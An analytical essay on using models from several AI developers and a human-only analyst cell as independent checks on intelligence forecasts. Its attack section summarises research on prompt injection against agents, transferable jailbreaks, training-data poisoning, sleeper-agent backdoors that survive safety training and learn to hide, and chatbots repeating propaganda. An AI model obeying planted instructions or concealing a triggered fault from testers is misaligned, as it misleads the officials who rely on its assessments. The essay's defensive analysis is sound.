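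Other results also do not divide neatly by country. Jensen and colleagues decline to attribute differences to a model's country of origin, since Chinese developers made both the most and the least escalatory models in their test. In Solopova and colleagues' simulations, the French model Mistral agreed with Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, while the two outliers were the American model Grok and the Chinese model Qwen. All of this evidence concerns disagreement rather than accuracy, so a foreign model that differs from the others may simply be wrong more often.

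A foreign model may also be least reliable on questions about its own country. Adl and Williams cite Chang and colleagues' finding that models tend to favour their home country and more readily accept false but positive claims about leaders they favour. In principle this could help, because if an American model overstates the threat from a Chinese build-up and a Chinese model understates it, the average may be closer to the truth than either estimate. But the service would have to know that the two biases were about the same size, and one of the models might be right.

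The security risk depends on where the model runs. If a foreign company hosts it, the company receives the four hundred reports and the question, and could learn what the service has collected and what the cabinet is unsure about. Several foreign models have open weights, so a government can run them on its own isolated computers and send nothing abroad. But the government still can't tell by inspecting the weights what the developer trained the model to do.

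The loss of trust is harder to fix. Suppose the mobilising country is China and a Chinese model puts the chance of an attack at 10%. Ministers may reasonably ignore the estimate, and an adjudicator who knows they will has little reason to report it. The channel would then have no influence when its estimate differs from the others. American models are foreign to governments outside the United States, and Adl and Williams suggest that choosing an AI system for diplomatic or policy work can become a question of sovereignty.

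A model from an allied country would be easier to trust, but the one clear example, Mistral, behaved much like the American models in Solopova and colleagues' simulations. A government could test at little risk whether a foreign model makes different errors from its main model by running an open-weight one on unclassified forecasting questions for several months. If the foreign model's errors overlapped with the main model's as much as a domestic competitor's did, there would be no reason to use it in a crisis.

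## How each design can be compromised or lost

An adversary looks for whatever a service's channels have in common, so correlations between their accidental errors don't measure how well they would withstand an attack. The table lists the stages an assessment passes through, from the raw evidence to the cabinet, and the channels an attack at each stage would reach.

| Point of attack | What an adversary could do | First model | Second developer's model | Human-only cell |
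|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, aimed at people | Stage a false exercise or supply a false source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence, aimed at models | Hide instructions in a document | Yes | Often | No |
| Training data | Publish text that developers will collect | Yes | Probably, if its developer collected the same pages | Only if analysts read and believe the pages |
| Developer | Recruit an employee or force the service offline | Yes | No, unless it descends from the first model | No |
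| Hosting and integration software | Break into the platform | Yes | Yes, if it runs on the same platform | Partly, if its databases run there |
| Analysts | Recruit one | Yes, if that person runs the model | Yes, if that person runs the model | Yes |
| Adjudicator | Recruit the person, or corrupt the model, that compares the assessments | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These entries are inferred from how the parts connect, because no published test appears to have attacked a whole arrangement of this kind. The only attack that clearly leaves the second model safe is one on the first model's developer.

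### Planted evidence

False evidence that persuades people will usually mislead models too, as the invented blood delivery would and Curveball's reports might have. Egypt's attack on Israel in October 1973 is a closer parallel to the cabinet's problem. Egypt presented its build-up along the Suez Canal as an annual exercise. Israel had already called up some reserves that May, at considerable expense, and no attack had followed. In October, Israeli military intelligence rated war unlikely until almost the last moment. A model given the same reports and history would probably have done the same, because the earlier alerts had all ended without an attack.

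The night before the attack, Israel finally got a clear warning from Ashraf Marwan, a well-placed Egyptian who was passing information to Mossad. His warning was new evidence, which a second team could not have produced by rereading the old reports. Some Israelis later suspected that he was a double agent, so even this source was open to doubt.

Other planted evidence works only on machines. A document can carry instructions that a person wouldn't notice or would find odd, but that a model may follow. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million such attempts against 22 AI agents, models that can use tools and carry out tasks. Only about 3% of the attempts, or more than 60,000, made an agent break its rules, but nearly every agent did so on most of the tested behaviours within a hundred tries.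 An adversary could practise on the commercial version of a model before sending anything to the government.

Attacks that worked on one model in the competition often worked on others. An older experiment suggests this is more likely when the models are related. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues developed attacks on open models and tried them unchanged on commercial ones. The attacks got past the safety rules of Google's PaLM 2 about two-thirds of the time and those of Claude 2 about 2% of the time. They worked particularly well on OpenAI's models, possibly because the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

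All of these models are obsolete, and the attacks were meant to produce forbidden content, not a wrong assessment. But the gap between 2% and two-thirds suggests that a second developer's model may protect either well or poorly against such an attack. A service could find out how well its own pair of models protects it by running known attacks on both and counting how many succeed on each model and how many succeed on both. The last count matters most, because an adversary will choose an attack that works on both.

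### Poisoned training data

An adversary can also act long before the crisis, by publishing text that developers will collect for training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 planted documents were enough to change the behaviour of each model tested, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. A hundred documents did not work reliably. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. These results contradict the common assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the text, which would make very large models safer because their training data would dilute the planted documents.

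The planted behaviour was crude: when a prompt contained a particular phrase, the model produced gibberish, which any analyst would notice. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models are thought to have. The study leaves open whether the finding holds in models that large, or for subtler effects such as treating one country's build-ups as harmless. Further training on clean text also weakened the effect.

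If the finding holds for frontier models, buying from a second developer offers less protection than one might expect. The same 250 web pages could compromise the models of every developer that collects them, because the number needed would be the same for each. A service's protection would then depend on developers filtering their data differently, and they rarely disclose how they filter it.

Testing may not reveal such a fault either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly only when a certain signal appeared in the prompt. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against examples of bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to hide it better. A model with such a fault could answer three hundred test questions well and then fail in a real crisis.

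Distillation could spread a planted habit from one model to another. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up another's traits even from seemingly unrelated training text, but not when the two had different base models. A hidden fault may therefore spread more easily within a family than between families. However, this finding applies only to unrelated text, so a model distilled on a rival's answers about mobilisations could still pick up the rival's faults.

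### Propaganda that chatbots repeat

A state can also influence models without any hidden signal, by publishing its claims in large quantities. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells its ratings, investigated a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda, which had published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on fifteen of the network's false claims, and the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. All ten repeated false claims at least sometimes, and seven cited articles from the network as sources.

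NewsGuard's August 2025 audit tested ten chatbots on false claims from several origins that were then circulating in the news. The chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard attributed the rise partly to product changes. In 2024 the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions, but by 2025 they were searching the web and answering every question. Rates for individual products ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot. Each rate is based on only thirty questions, so Claude's 10% and Gemini's 17% differ by two answers. Two-thirds of the questions were also worded to draw out the false claim.

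In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less repetition. About 5% of the answers from the four chatbots they tested repeated Kremlin-linked disinformation, and about 8% referred to the network's sites. They suggest that chatbots use these sites mainly when reliable sources have published little on a subject, which would explain the result even if no campaign to manipulate the models had succeeded. The studies' results probably differ because the researchers chose and worded their questions differently.

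The cabinet should still worry that both models may rely on the same sources. Reliable reporting on five brigades near a remote border may be scarce for the first day, and the mobilising country's own sites may fill the gap. Two models that search the web would then find the same few pages. The service can prevent this by turning off web search and giving both models only the four hundred reports, though the models would still have whatever they learned in training.

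Ordinary search engines can compromise the human-only cell because some now place an AI-written summary above the results. An analyst who reads one has consulted a language model, probably without thinking of it that way. A strict cell would need a search tool without these summaries.

### The developer and the platform

An employee of a developer could alter a model, its standing instructions or an update, and every customer would receive the change. A second model family would be unaffected unless it descends from the altered model. Buying from another developer protects more clearly against this attack than against any other, provided the same people do not handle both models afterwards.

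A government usually reaches its models through a platform that stores the documents, builds the prompts and controls access. A recent breach shows the risk of depending on such a platform, although it is not known to have involved language models. In November 2026, *U.S. Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform targeted in hack*, a Reuters article carried by Global News, reported that hackers had entered Cloud One, the cloud system that runs many of the US Air Force's applications. Cloud One combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet. According to one source, the hackers used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the software from which administrators manage the whole system. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were or whether they took any data.

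Having four suppliers therefore gave no protection against a fault in the layer above them. The response to the discovery also caused a loss of service. It blocked updates to applications already running on Cloud One, so Air Force staff could not fix newly disclosed flaws, and some administrators lost their access rights.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the shared layer matters. Suppose that in a given year an intruder has a 5% chance of corrupting any one model directly, and a 2% chance of corrupting the platform and every model on it. The chance that a service with one model has a corrupted assessment is

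0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 6.9%

With two models on the platform, the chance that both are corrupted is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05² ≈ 2.2%

Adding a third model on the same platform lowers the chance that all are corrupted only to 2.0%. Keeping two models but moving one to a separate platform with the same risks lowers the chance that both are corrupted to 0.069², or about 0.5%, as long as the platforms do not rely on the same vulnerable software.

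The separate platform also raises the chance that at least one of the two models is corrupted, from 11.6% to 13.3%. Adding channels makes it harder to mislead the cabinet but easier to spy on it, because every channel has to receive the four hundred reports and an adversary may need to corrupt only one model to steal them.

### A spy among the analysts

A human-only cell has no model to poison, but its members can be disloyal. Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she became its senior analyst on Cuba. According to the FBI's account, she memorised documents at work and typed up their contents at home rather than carrying them out. She revealed the identities of American undercover officers to Cuba, and she also briefed senior US officials on the country.

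The agency had chances to catch her. Montes passed a polygraph test in 1994. In 1996 a colleague reported a suspicion about her, and a security officer interviewed her but found nothing to act on. The officer remembered the interview four years later, when he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, after sixteen years, and she was sentenced to twenty-five years in prison.

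Her influence on assessments is harder to judge than her theft of secrets. She contributed to a 1998 Pentagon report that described Cuba's armed forces as a minor threat, but that conclusion may have been right, because the Cuban military had shrunk after losing Soviet support. A record of accuracy therefore gives little protection against a spy. Someone who gives good assessments for years and slants one at a critical moment will score well on every test, as will a model with a hidden trigger.

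The scale of the damage depends on how many people rely on the compromised source. If one of the six analysts in the cell secretly lowers her estimate of the probability of an attack by forty percentage points, the cell's average falls by less than seven points. It may fall further if the others defer to her, as colleagues might have deferred to Montes on Cuba. If a corrupted model lowers its estimate by forty points, an equally weighted average of the model and the cell falls by twenty. The model could also affect analysis of every other subject for which the service uses it.

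Running a spy and planting text in training data place different burdens on an adversary. Cuba spent years running Montes and had to put handlers at risk, though she acted mostly from conviction and took little money. Planting 250 web pages costs almost nothing, but the attacker can't be sure that a developer will collect the pages or that the effect will survive later training. A spy can also report what the cabinet knows, which text planted in training data cannot do by itself.

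A service can examine a model much more thoroughly than a person. It can ask a model the same question a thousand times with small changes, whereas an analyst would notice after the second or third. It can also keep a copy of the model and rerun an old assessment, but it cannot recreate an analyst's state of mind from 1996. These methods work best on faults that appear often, so a fault with a rare trigger could go undetected for as long as Montes's spying did despite the polygraph.

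A service can end a spy's access within a day of discovery, and it can switch off a compromised model just as quickly if it has a spare. Correcting the record takes longer in both cases. If the platform has kept logs, the service can list every assessment the model influenced, but nobody has a log of what Montes said to colleagues over sixteen years. Repairing the model may require its developer to find the planted text and retrain the model, and the developer may never find that text.

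### The adjudicator

All the channels' work passes through the adjudicator, so compromising the adjudicator can remove the benefit of their independence even if the channels themselves are secure. A disloyal official could hold back the cell's dissent until after the cabinet had met, or describe it as a minor difference of emphasis. The cabinet would see what looked like one agreed assessment and have no reason to ask for another.

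A model used as the adjudicator can be attacked by technical means. If it belongs to the main model's family, an attack that works on the main model will probably work on it too. Hidden instructions in one channel's draft could also affect how it treats the other drafts. A human adjudicator who reads the drafts in full is not vulnerable to that attack, but can be bribed, pressured or worn down by tiredness. The adjudicator is the best target for an adversary who can reach only one point in the system.

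### Losing a supplier: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 shows how a government can lose access to a model without any attack. According to the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

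The department had few alternatives to Claude. An official told Axios, in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), that replacing it quickly would be difficult because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. Claude was the only model approved for classified settings until late February 2026, when xAI, the developer of Grok, became the second company to gain approval, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

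On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, "effective immediately" (Fortune, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The label could force other contractors to stop using Claude too. But Cameron Stanley, the department's digital and AI chief, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start replacing the tools used for operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

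The delay had practical causes. Staff have to remove each integration separately, and any replacement needs security approval before it touches a classified system, according to Scientific American. Claude was also part of Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates. Analysts used Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage and fed the data into Claude and other models. A source who had seen a demonstration said that officials often used the technology for one-page briefs to their superiors, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC article on MyJoyOnline.

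Accounts conflict on when the migration ended. Vincent reports that on 10 September Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". On 5 October the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and it gave MeriTalk the same statement. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, and that Claude had been part of Maven.

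By the official account, the move took 220 days and missed its first deadline. Michael's later description was slightly narrower than the October statement. Asked on CNBC on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied "Not for sort of war activities" and also said it was not being used for supply chain activities or the uses the company refuses, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

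The two courts reached different results because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down the designation made under a law about the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system, and the majority held that it does not require hostile intent, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

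The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the deployed model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also cited requests that the model had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. On this reading, a developer can be a supply chain risk because of how it trains its model, even if nobody has tampered with it. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

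Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon may keep excluding Claude.

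When a service that uses a second AI model as a check changes the supplier of its first, it has to measure the error correlation between the two again, because the old figure describes a model it no longer uses. The migration figures leave out this work. Measuring the correlation on live forecasts could again take thirty weeks, about as long as the Pentagon needed to move. Until then, the service would not know whether the new model repeats the second model's mistakes. A human-only cell could keep working as before, since it does not depend on either model.

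### The multi-vendor response

The Pentagon responded by buying from more companies. In May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks that handle secret information and a further level for highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026).

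Eight vendors do not necessarily supply eight model families. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon are cloud companies that also host other developers' models, and at least one NVIDIA model is derived from Meta's Llama. A service that picked two vendors from the list could end up with the same model on two clouds.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. It also orders them to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies,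 though they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

Officials gave several reasons for the change, all concerned with supply and performance:

- The memorandum blames earlier administrations for dependence on single vendors and promises a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict". A fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, adds that this dependence had left troops "exposed".
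- The Pentagon said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one company that makes leaving it difficult, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.
- Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors.

These are good reasons for having a replacement ready, and the Anthropic case supports them, but none of them is about catching mistakes. Nothing in the public text of NSPM-11 requires an agency to put the same question to two models, keep their assessments apart until both are finished, or measure how often they are wrong together. The memorandum does order common methods for testing AI systems, and a classified annex, due within 90 days, may go further. But an agency could comply with the public text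 by using one model for translation, another for satellite images and a third for drafting. Each question would then get only one assessment, and a mistake by any of the three models could reach the final text.

Some of the memorandum's provisions could make channels more alike. It orders the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy to start joint exchanges of data and models for common tasks. This avoids duplicated work, but a corrupted dataset in the exchange would reach every agency that used it. Developers that tune their government versions to the same requirements may also produce more similar models, though nobody appears to have measured this.

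Several models can share one platform, such as Maven. If a fault in Maven attached the wrong date to a satellite image, every model would receive that date, and changing the model would not remove the error. Some American allies also use Maven to share intelligence with Washington, so an ally's confirmation might depend on the same faulty image. Before the Iraq war, allied services similarly relied on the same human sources.

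Michael's comments suggest that the department values its models for their different strengths. He said that soldiers working on Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, and that each model had different attributes "depending on the mission". Choosing the best model for each mission is a sensible way to use several vendors, but each mission then relies on only one model.

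## Combining human-only and multi-model channels

An intelligence service can use models from several AI developers and keep a group of analysts away from all of them, and the cabinet may still receive only one independent opinion. Whether this happens depends on the order in which people and models see the evidence and each other's answers. Four arrangements cover most of the possibilities, and each can lose its independence at a different step.

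### Four arrangements

Under the most cautious arrangement, every assessment stays sealed until all are finished. The model-assisted team, the staff running a second developer's model, and the human-only cell receive the same four hundred reports. By hour twenty, each files a probability that any of the five brigades will cross the border within fourteen days, and lists the reports it relied on most. A registrar records when each assessment was filed and hands all three to the adjudicator together. The channels may share errors from the start, because they all read the invented claim about the blood. They can also lose their independence during the day if a member of the cell asks a friend on the model team how things look.

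The comparison exposes the cell's members to the models' arguments, so their next assessment of the same crisis won't be independent. If the crisis lasts two weeks and the cabinet wants a daily update, the service has an independent check only on the first day. It could keep three of the six analysts away from the comparison, but a cell of three will probably make larger errors than a cell of six.

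In a cheaper arrangement without a separate cell, each analyst reads the reports and writes down a probability before seeing the models' answers, and may then revise it. Ghanem recommends this order for people who check a machine's work, and cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which it reduced over-reliance on the machine. Ghanem has not tested the hypothesis that this order also lowers the correlation between the person's errors and the machine's.

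The revised figure may be a good estimate, but it is a poor check on the model. Suppose the analysts' errors are 30% larger than the model's and correlate with them at 0.3, as in the earlier comparison. If the analysts move halfway towards the model's estimate, their errors become about 7% smaller than the model's, but the correlation rises to 0.75, almost the 0.77 between the two models. In the border case, analysts who start at 40% and see the model's 80% would file 60%, and an adjudicator who receives only the 60% learns little about how far they disagreed. The service therefore has to pass on the first figure as well. That figure may also be worse if analysts put less work into it because they expect to revise it.

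When time is very short, a service may put the question to two models and have analysts examine only the cases where the models disagree. This saves many hours, but nobody examines a mistake that both models make. In the earlier example, two frontier models both miss 48 of a thousand attacks and disagree on another 104. Analysts would examine the 104 but not the 48. If they also checked a random tenth of the cases where the models agree, they would see about five of the 48. Analysts who review a disagreement also start with two model-written arguments, so they may choose between them even when neither is right.

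Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, suggest a safer version for medicine in which a doctor diagnoses every case. A second doctor joins only if the first is unsure or disagrees with the models' pooled answer.

The last arrangement reserves a human-only cell for a few kinds of question, such as an adversary's intentions or warning of an attack, and lets everyone else use AI. The service lists these questions in advance and gives the cell its own access to the raw reports. But somebody has to notice when a question belongs to the cell. If model-assisted analysts monitor the border daily, and their model classifies the first troop trains as routine, nobody alerts the cell. Its members will also have read background papers that colleagues wrote with AI over the previous year.

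Questions about intentions are worth reserving for human-only analysis because a shared mistake about an attack could do so much harm, and because these questions are rare enough for six people to handle. Nobody has shown that people are better at them than models, and the human analysts in the 1976 Team B exercise misjudged Soviet objectives.

### Three channels in the worked example

In the earlier comparison, the main model's variance fell from 1 to 0.885 with a second model correlated at 0.77, and to 0.805 with a human-only cell whose errors are 30% larger and correlate at 0.3. A service that has all three can start by averaging the two models, which gives a channel with a spread of √0.885, or 0.94. This channel's correlation with the cell is slightly higher than either model's, at 0.3/0.94, or 0.32. The formula for two channels then gives

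0.885 × 1.69 × (1 − 0.32²) / (0.885 + 1.69 − 2 × 0.32 × 0.94 × 1.3) ≈ 0.75

where 1.69 is the cell's variance. The best weights are 28% on the cell and 36% on each model. The next table repeats the calculation for higher correlations between the cell and the models.

| Cell's correlation with each model | Variance, one model and cell | Variance, two models and cell | Best weight on the cell | Variance, two models and cell, equal weights |
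|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.805 | 0.749 | 28% | 0.754 |
| 0.45 | 0.887 | 0.821 | 21% | 0.841 |
| 0.60 | 0.957 | 0.874 | 10% | 0.928 |
| 0.68 | 0.985 | 0.885 | 0% | 0.974 |

Adding the cell to two models lowers the variance by 15% if its correlation with them is 0.3, by 7% at 0.45, by about 1% at 0.6 and not at all at 0.68. The second model becomes slightly more useful as the cell's correlation with the models rises. Adding it to one model and the cell lowers the variance by 7% at a correlation of 0.3 and by 9% at 0.6. The cell also helps less if the models are more independent of each other. If their correlation were 0.42, the variance would be 0.71 with the two models alone, and adding a cell correlated with them at 0.3 would lower it to 0.65.

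Equal weights are nearly optimal when the correlation between the cell's errors and the models' errors is 0.3, but above about 0.53 they make the estimate worse than leaving the cell out. A fixed weight of 20% on the cell is safer. It gives variances of 0.759, 0.821 and 0.884 in the first three rows, which are close to the best possible and never worse than using the two models alone. A service that has not yet measured its correlations could start with that weight, provided it has some reason to think the cell's errors are only about 30% larger than a model's.

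### Evidence from diagnosis

The correlation of 0.3 is invented. Researchers have measured correlations in medicine, where they can compare diagnoses with known answers. Zöller and colleagues used 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on written case descriptions. Doctors had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same descriptions to five models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. They then pooled the lists, giving more points to higher-ranked diagnoses and to sources with better records.

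The five models together did better than 85% of the doctors. Yet adding one doctor improved every model's results, and mixed groups of doctors and models did better than groups of only doctors or only models. For a group of doctors, adding one of the two best models helped more than adding another doctor. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to doctors and models making different errors. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they were less likely than two models to have chosen the same wrong diagnosis.

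Applying the earlier formula for joint misses to the published percentages also gives an estimate of the correlation between people's misses and the AI's. The last row comes from a breast screening study described below.

| People and AI | People miss | AI misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor, best model | 49% | 34% | 24% | 17% | 0.31 |
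| Five doctors, best model | 22% | 34% | 15% | 7% | 0.39 |
| Five doctors, weakest model | 22% | 54% | 19% | 12% | 0.33 |
| One radiologist, best algorithm | 23% | 18% | 11% | 4% | 0.45 |

A group of five doctors resembles the best model more than one doctor does, as the average of six analysts did in an earlier example. If the human-only cell's correlation with the models were also between 0.3 and 0.45, adding the cell to two models would lower their variance by between 15% and 7%. The correlation might be higher for crisis forecasts, because unforeseeable events can cause the same errors in people and models. Part of the doctors' 49% may also come from their shorter lists.

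These cases differ from the border case in ways that make the combination look more effective. The researchers' medical vocabulary has more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers are spread over many diagnoses while right ones agree. That can't happen on a yes-or-no question, where all wrong answers are the same. The platform's editors had also checked that each description contained enough information to support the diagnosis, and nobody had planted a false symptom. Zöller and colleagues call the gain an upper limit on what a clinic could expect.

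Adding more models also improves accuracy on open-ended questions, with diminishing returns. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), single models included the right diagnosis among their top five in 59% of cases, pairs in 69%, groups of three in 75% and groups of four in 78%.

A human channel may add little on cases that every model gets wrong. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared a commercial diagnostic product, four other AI systems and doctors on 150 primary care cases. In eight cases, no AI system ranked the correct diagnosis first, and in seven of those, every doctor who answered was also wrong. Eight cases is a very small sample, and some of the reference answers may have been wrong, but the pattern fits the concern that a well-disguised attack would deceive all the channels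 at once.

### Evidence from breast screening

Breast screening resembles attack warning more closely, because a radiologist gives a yes-or-no answer about a rare, dangerous event and a false alarm can do harm. In Europe two radiologists normally read each image, so researchers can replace one of them with an algorithm and compare the results. These algorithms analyse images and are not language models.

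Salim, Wåhlin and colleagues (2020), in *External Evaluation of 3 Commercial Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, tested algorithms from three vendors on images from 8,805 women in Stockholm, 739 of whom had cancer. They set each algorithm to flag the same share of healthy women as the first radiologist, 3.4%. At that setting, the best algorithm caught 82% of the cancers and the first radiologist caught 77%. Counting a flag from either one raised the share to 88.6%, more than two radiologists caught together. The other two algorithms each caught 67% on their own, so either would have been a much weaker second reader.

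The extra detections came with more false alarms. The radiologist and algorithm together flagged 7.0% of healthy women, about twice the rate of either alone, so their false alarms hardly ever coincided. If five women in a thousand have cancer, adding the algorithm would find about one more cancer in every 1,800 women and flag more than sixty additional healthy women for each one. Radiologists can easily discuss such cases before calling anyone back, but a cabinet cannot call up its reserves sixty times for each attack it would otherwise miss.

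Later trials tested this on current screening. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, run at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022 according to AuntMinnie, two radiologists and an algorithm read images from 55,581 women without seeing each other's results. HealthDay (2023) reports that one radiologist plus the algorithm was non-inferior to two radiologists, meaning that the data ruled out a loss larger than a preset margin. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, found that women recalled by the consensus meeting were more likely to have cancer if the algorithm had flagged the image than if a radiologist had. The algorithm's flags may have been more reliable, or the doctors may have followed up only the most convincing ones.

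*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of the largest randomised trial, in which the radiologists' readings were deliberately not independent of the AI. An algorithm scored each image from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, and the trial found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work, according to The ASCO Post. Among nearly 106,000 women, there were 1.55 cancers between screenings per thousand with AI and 1.76 without, which was again non-inferior, according to HealthDay (2026). Both the readers and the AI had missed these cancers, so shared misses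 did not increase with this design.

The *PRAIM Studie* also found better results with AI support. Radiologists using AI recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per thousand, against 38.3 without it), and more of those recalled had cancer (17.9%, against 14.9%). Letting AI direct people's attention can therefore improve results on ordinary cases. But an army planning a surprise attack, unlike a tumour, might study the algorithm and change its appearance to avoid detection. Researchers can also detect a rise in shared misses among a hundred thousand women within two years, whereas an intelligence service may see only one real attack in a decade.

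AI assistance can also make people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people diagnosed cancer with or without a predictive AI. Those without it were right 67.8% of the time. Their majority votes were right 70.5% of the time, but would have reached 75.6% if their errors had been independent. Having the AI while they worked cut a measure of people's shared errors from 47 to 26, presumably because it corrected mistakes that most of them made. The study compares people with one another, so it doesn't show how far their remaining errors matched the AI's, which a service needs to know about its cell.

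### Pooled forecasts from people and models

Forecasting questions are the closest in form to the cabinet's, but there is less evidence on combining people with models for these than for other types of question. In the second part of the tournament study by Schoenegger and colleagues, GPT-4 and Claude 2 could revise their forecasts after seeing the human crowd's median. This improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate. This is a reason to record forecasts separately and combine them afterwards, though both models are now obsolete.

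Spiro's figures suggest that a strong crowd would gain little from adding a weaker model. If the crowd's errors and the model's correlated at 0.6, the best mixture would give the model a weight of 14% and reduce squared error only from the crowd's 0.084 to 0.082. A current model given the same reports as the analysts should contribute more.

Douven pooled models without people but tested whether an adjudicator can learn the weights from past questions. A simple statistical method trained on 160 older questions had a squared error of 0.241 on 94 newer ones, against 0.313 for a plain average. This is a large improvement, but the learned pool did only slightly better than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. The method gave more weight to models with unusual errors than to accurate ones, and nine of the fifteen weights were negative. A service could learn such weights for its routine questions,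 but it would have far fewer past questions about attacks to learn from. Questions on forecasting sites also seldom concern events that someone is trying to hide.

### What a split should trigger

Norway's breast screening programme has a written rule for disagreements. According to *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*, two radiologists separately score each breast from 1, for normal, to 5, for high suspicion of cancer. If either gives a 2 or higher, the case goes to a consensus meeting. The threshold is low, but crossing it leads only to a discussion.

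A service could adopt the same principle. If any channel puts the chance of attack above a level fixed beforehand, the adjudicator calls a meeting with one person from each channel, and the reserves stay at home for now. The participants first compare the reports each channel relied on. In the border case, they might find that the model's 80% depends on the blood delivery and the cell's 40% on the ammunition left at the barracks. The service should then use the remaining hours to seek new evidence that could settle the difference, such as by questioning the officer who runs the source or photographing the ammunition depots again. Israel's clearest warning in 1973 also came from new evidence. If time runs out, the cabinet should receive both probabilities and the disputed reports, because an average of 60% would hide the reason for the disagreement.

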